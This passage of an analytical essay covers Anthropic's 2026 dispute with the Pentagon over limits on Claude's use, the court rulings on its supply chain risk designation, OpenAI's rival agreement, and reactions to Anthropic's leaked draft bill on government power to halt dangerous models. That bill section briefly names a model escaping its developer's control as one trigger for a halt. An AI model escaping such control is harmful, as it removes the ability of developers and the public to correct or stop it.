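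Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defence secretary), met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers and would never let a supplier hold a veto over it. This argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's executives, and a company that decides which lawful operations are acceptable gains some power over public policy. Amodei replied that the Pentagon makes military decisions and was free to choose another supplier, and that Anthropic would help it switch.

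Hegseth also threatened that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would either designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

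Anthropic did not give in. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, tried to reach Amodei and was told that Amodei was meeting his leadership team and needed more time. At 5:14 p.m. Hegseth announced the designation, which the government had never used against an American company before.

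### Two designations in two courts

The government designated Anthropic under two laws. On 9 March the company challenged one designation in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. It has won the California case and is losing the Washington one.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but the evidence did not suggest that officials really feared sabotage. On 4 March, days after Hegseth's announcement, Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here" to a contract. By August the government was discussing the use of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called the ruling a major legal victory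 for the company.

In April, the Washington court had refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it gave more weight to the military's choices during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates to it, so the government did not have to show that the company meant any harm. Contractors who use Claude in federal work therefore still face legal risk, despite the ruling in California.

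On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### How Anthropic's people lined up

Anthropic closed ranks in public, and no executive or employee is known to have openly opposed the refusal. This is a clearer case of united caution than "Pacing the Frontier", which had no opponent. However, leaders and staff were defending limits the company already had, and it had dropped most of its other restrictions during the negotiations.

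In private they disagreed about tactics. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in March that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed the company and the Pentagon had been very close to a deal, and that they were pressing him and the Pentagon to resume talks quietly. Curi later reported that researchers had complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal. Both accounts could be true, since the people who wanted to resume talks may not have been the researchers who made agreement harder. Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders speculated some staff would resign if Anthropic gave in. Nobody tested this, but Amodei must have considered the possibility.

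Investors were divided. Insiders told Axios that a lasting ban could cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in contracts. But Claude became the most downloaded app in the Apple and Android stores after the break, and one investor quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the dispute would benefit the company overall. Employees who expected a loss could see that the refusal also attracted customers, so owning shares did not clearly give them a reason to want the company to give in.

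Amodei also attacked OpenAI, which had signed its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of the deadline. According to The Decoder, he told staff in a leaked message that Sam Altman was undercutting public support for Anthropic and so making it easier for the administration to punish the company. A shared rival can unite a group, but the leak gave the Pentagon another grievance. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone, said he had written the message within hours of the government's announcements, and denied that the company had leaked it.

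### Letters from rival workforces

Before the deadline, more than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits (Fortune, 2026). They wrote that the Pentagon's negotiators were "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in OPB, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026). A coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company asked those employers to refuse similar demands (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, 2026). In March, a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

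The signatories had correctly identified Anthropic's weakness. The Pentagon needed only one capable supplier to accept its terms, whereas the companies could protect the limits only if all of them refused. Suppose three companies could do the work and each had an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all three would refuse is

0.8³ ≈ 51%

With a fourth company, it falls to 41%. The Pentagon's actual position was even stronger because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted "all lawful purposes" in other contracts. A letter from a few hundred staff could show executives that their researchers would welcome a refusal, but it could not commit any company to refusing.

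### OpenAI's agreement and its staff

On the day of the deadline, Altman defended Anthropic in a television interview, criticised the Pentagon's threats and suggested that most of the field shared the same limits. That night he announced that OpenAI would supply models for classified work.

OpenAI explained its reasons in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It claimed to have protected both of Anthropic's limits and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions about people, such as social credit scores. It also said it had told the government not to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and had asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms.

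OpenAI's published contract allowed its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". It barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control, and it tied its limits on surveillance to existing law. Amodei had objected that existing law permits too much. OpenAI answered that the contract applied those laws and policies as they stood in February 2026, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing the laws or policies later.

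OpenAI relied mainly on technical controls. Its models would run only on cloud systems where the company could operate its own filters, and staff with security clearance would monitor their use. This is an advantage over Anthropic's old contract, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. OpenAI also argued that a model in the cloud could not power a fully autonomous weapon, because the weapon would need the model on board. This argument is less convincing for a drone with a reliable data link. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof of the protections, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claims about surveillance misleading at best.

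OpenAI amended the agreement on 2 March, after a backlash from employees and the public. Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", The Decoder reported. The new wording forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies, the practice Amodei had warned about. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Staff and customers complained at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much of the change was due to staff.

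Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned on 7 March. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation than OpenAI gave them. She supported national security work in general and spoke warmly of her colleagues. No large group followed her. Many of those who had signed the February letter may have thought the amended terms were good enough, or preferred to monitor the contract from inside the company.

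### Mission, ownership, hiring and the threat itself

Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who study companies controlled by nonprofits, attribute the contrast to ownership in *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). They argue that Anthropic's trust exists to keep the company to its mission, so its directors cannot easily justify a controversial contract by the money it brings in. Since its restructuring, OpenAI has also provided income to a foundation that pays for health programmes and other charity, so its board can present a Pentagon contract as a way to fund good works.

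By their argument, each board could defend its choice, but it does not follow that ownership caused that choice. No public record shows that Anthropic's trust took part in the decision. On paper, OpenAI's board should have been the stricter one, because its directors must decide safety questions by the mission alone. Google, an ordinary company controlled by its founders, gave up Project Maven though it had no trust or foundation. Ownership probably mattered more afterwards, because investors who disliked the cost of Anthropic's refusal had no simple way to replace Amodei.

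Anthropic's managers could expect support from staff because many recruits had chosen the company for its reputation for caution. But staff at OpenAI and Google wanted the same two limits, while their employers were already willing to accept "all lawful purposes" in some contracts. Anthropic was also defending terms that the Pentagon had accepted for years, whereas OpenAI was negotiating its first classified contract and could present any limit it obtained as a gain.

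Personalities also played a part. Almost everyone else involved in the talks told Axios that the two sides would have reached a deal without Hegseth and Amodei. Participants may find it easier to blame two difficult men than a disagreement of principle, but Michael's email of 4 March suggests that the remaining gap between the two sides was small.

The sociologist Lewis Coser argued in 1956 that conflict with outsiders unites a group only if its members already value the group and believe the threat concerns all of them. Both conditions held at Anthropic. A ban on its products threatened the company's income, its reputation and its reason for existing, and it came from officials who publicly insulted its chief executive. Google's employees in 2018 faced no such attack, so those who disliked the contract had only their own managers to oppose.

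By Coser's reasoning, the same treatment would probably have united most companies in anger at the government. It might not have united them behind a safeguard, because the quickest way to end such a threat is to accept the government's terms. If OpenAI had faced the loss of its government business just before a share sale, its staff might have rallied behind an executive who promised to sign. The threat explains much of Anthropic's unity, but the company's beliefs and leadership better explain why it united behind a safeguard.

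### When staff supported a bill that their employers opposed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the AI models that are most expensive to train. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules, not individual states. Anthropic criticised an early version, but after amendments Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

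That September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. They warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and help attackers damage critical infrastructure. Current staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta who signed broke with their companies' leaders. Anthropic's signatories risked much less, because their chief executive had already said nearly the same thing.

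Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The signatories had told him that some of the people building AI did not share their companies' objections, but they could not put pressure on him by quitting. Staff have more influence over their own employer's lobbying, and OpenAI has since backed bills in two states.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

The dispute over legislation reached Anthropic on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating privately in Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* explains that the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of harm above the threshold in California's SB 53 (50 deaths or severe injuries, or $1 billion in damage). The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's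 control.

The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court in Washington to stop the model, and no other federal agency could have done so independently. Wiblin adds that officials would have had to prove that nothing less restrictive would work, and that each order would have expired after 45 days. Keeping a model halted for 360 days would therefore have taken eight orders. If the government had a 90% chance of winning each one independently, its chance of winning all eight would be

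0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

In practice, a judge who had accepted the evidence once would probably accept it again, so the true figure would be higher. But each renewal would still give the developer another chance to win.

Critics objected most to the word "imminent". Wiblin doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would have met the standard. A court might have found that risk too uncertain, even though it amounts to 800 million expected deaths, while an attack about to kill 60 people would have qualified. The draft also listed the power to halt a dangerous model among those the states would lose. A drafting error left that clause without effect, but Wiblin thinks the intention was clear.

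In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's leaked draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal in the House of Representatives, and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi concluded that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to restrain everyone. In *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) described Anthropic, known for promoting safety, as now on the defensive.

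Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was more sympathetic, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and saying other leading companies had not offered as much. He agreed that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, chiefly in its powers over rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. But those are the powers a president who disliked a company could most easily abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry about this. Besides banning it from Pentagon contracts, the administration had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

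Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft translated the company's published proposals for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes his defence. Cimino said that federal law should override state rules only if it set a very strong national standard, and that the draft let states keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. The critics replied that the draft's standard was not strong. In June, Anthropic had said that states should keep full authority until a strong federal law existed.

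Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had promised a revision. Cimino said the revision would make clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. Wiblin noted that this still would not let a state itself halt a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but attributed the trouble to communication. The company does not appear to have published a revised text.

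No Anthropic employee is known to have publicly opposed the draft bill. This silence is weaker evidence of unity than the silence in February, when everyone at the company knew of Hegseth's demand before the deadline and the choice was simple enough to discuss casually. The bill was long and technical, and Wiblin complains that circulating it privately made it very hard for insiders to object. Some staff may have agreed with it, while others may have complained internally and helped bring about the promised revision.

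### The same distrust in both disputes

Anthropic distrusted the administration in February and again in October. In February, the government wanted to remove two limits on what Claude could be used for, and Anthropic's people kept a safeguard in place by standing together. In October, Anthropic's managers wanted to limit the government's power to stop a dangerous model, including one built by a more reckless competitor. If staff had united behind the draft, they would have helped weaken outside oversight.

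The contrast between the two cases is imperfect. Emergency powers can fail to protect the public if officials use them for political retaliation, and a court that demands evidence makes this harder. The refusal in February also didn't stop the military from using other suppliers' AI for the disputed purposes. But Anthropic could defend itself against political abuse without giving the Commerce Department sole control of the brake. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same Washington court. A judge could still reject a vindictive request, and a Commerce Secretary could no longer prevent a case from being heard by refusing to act.
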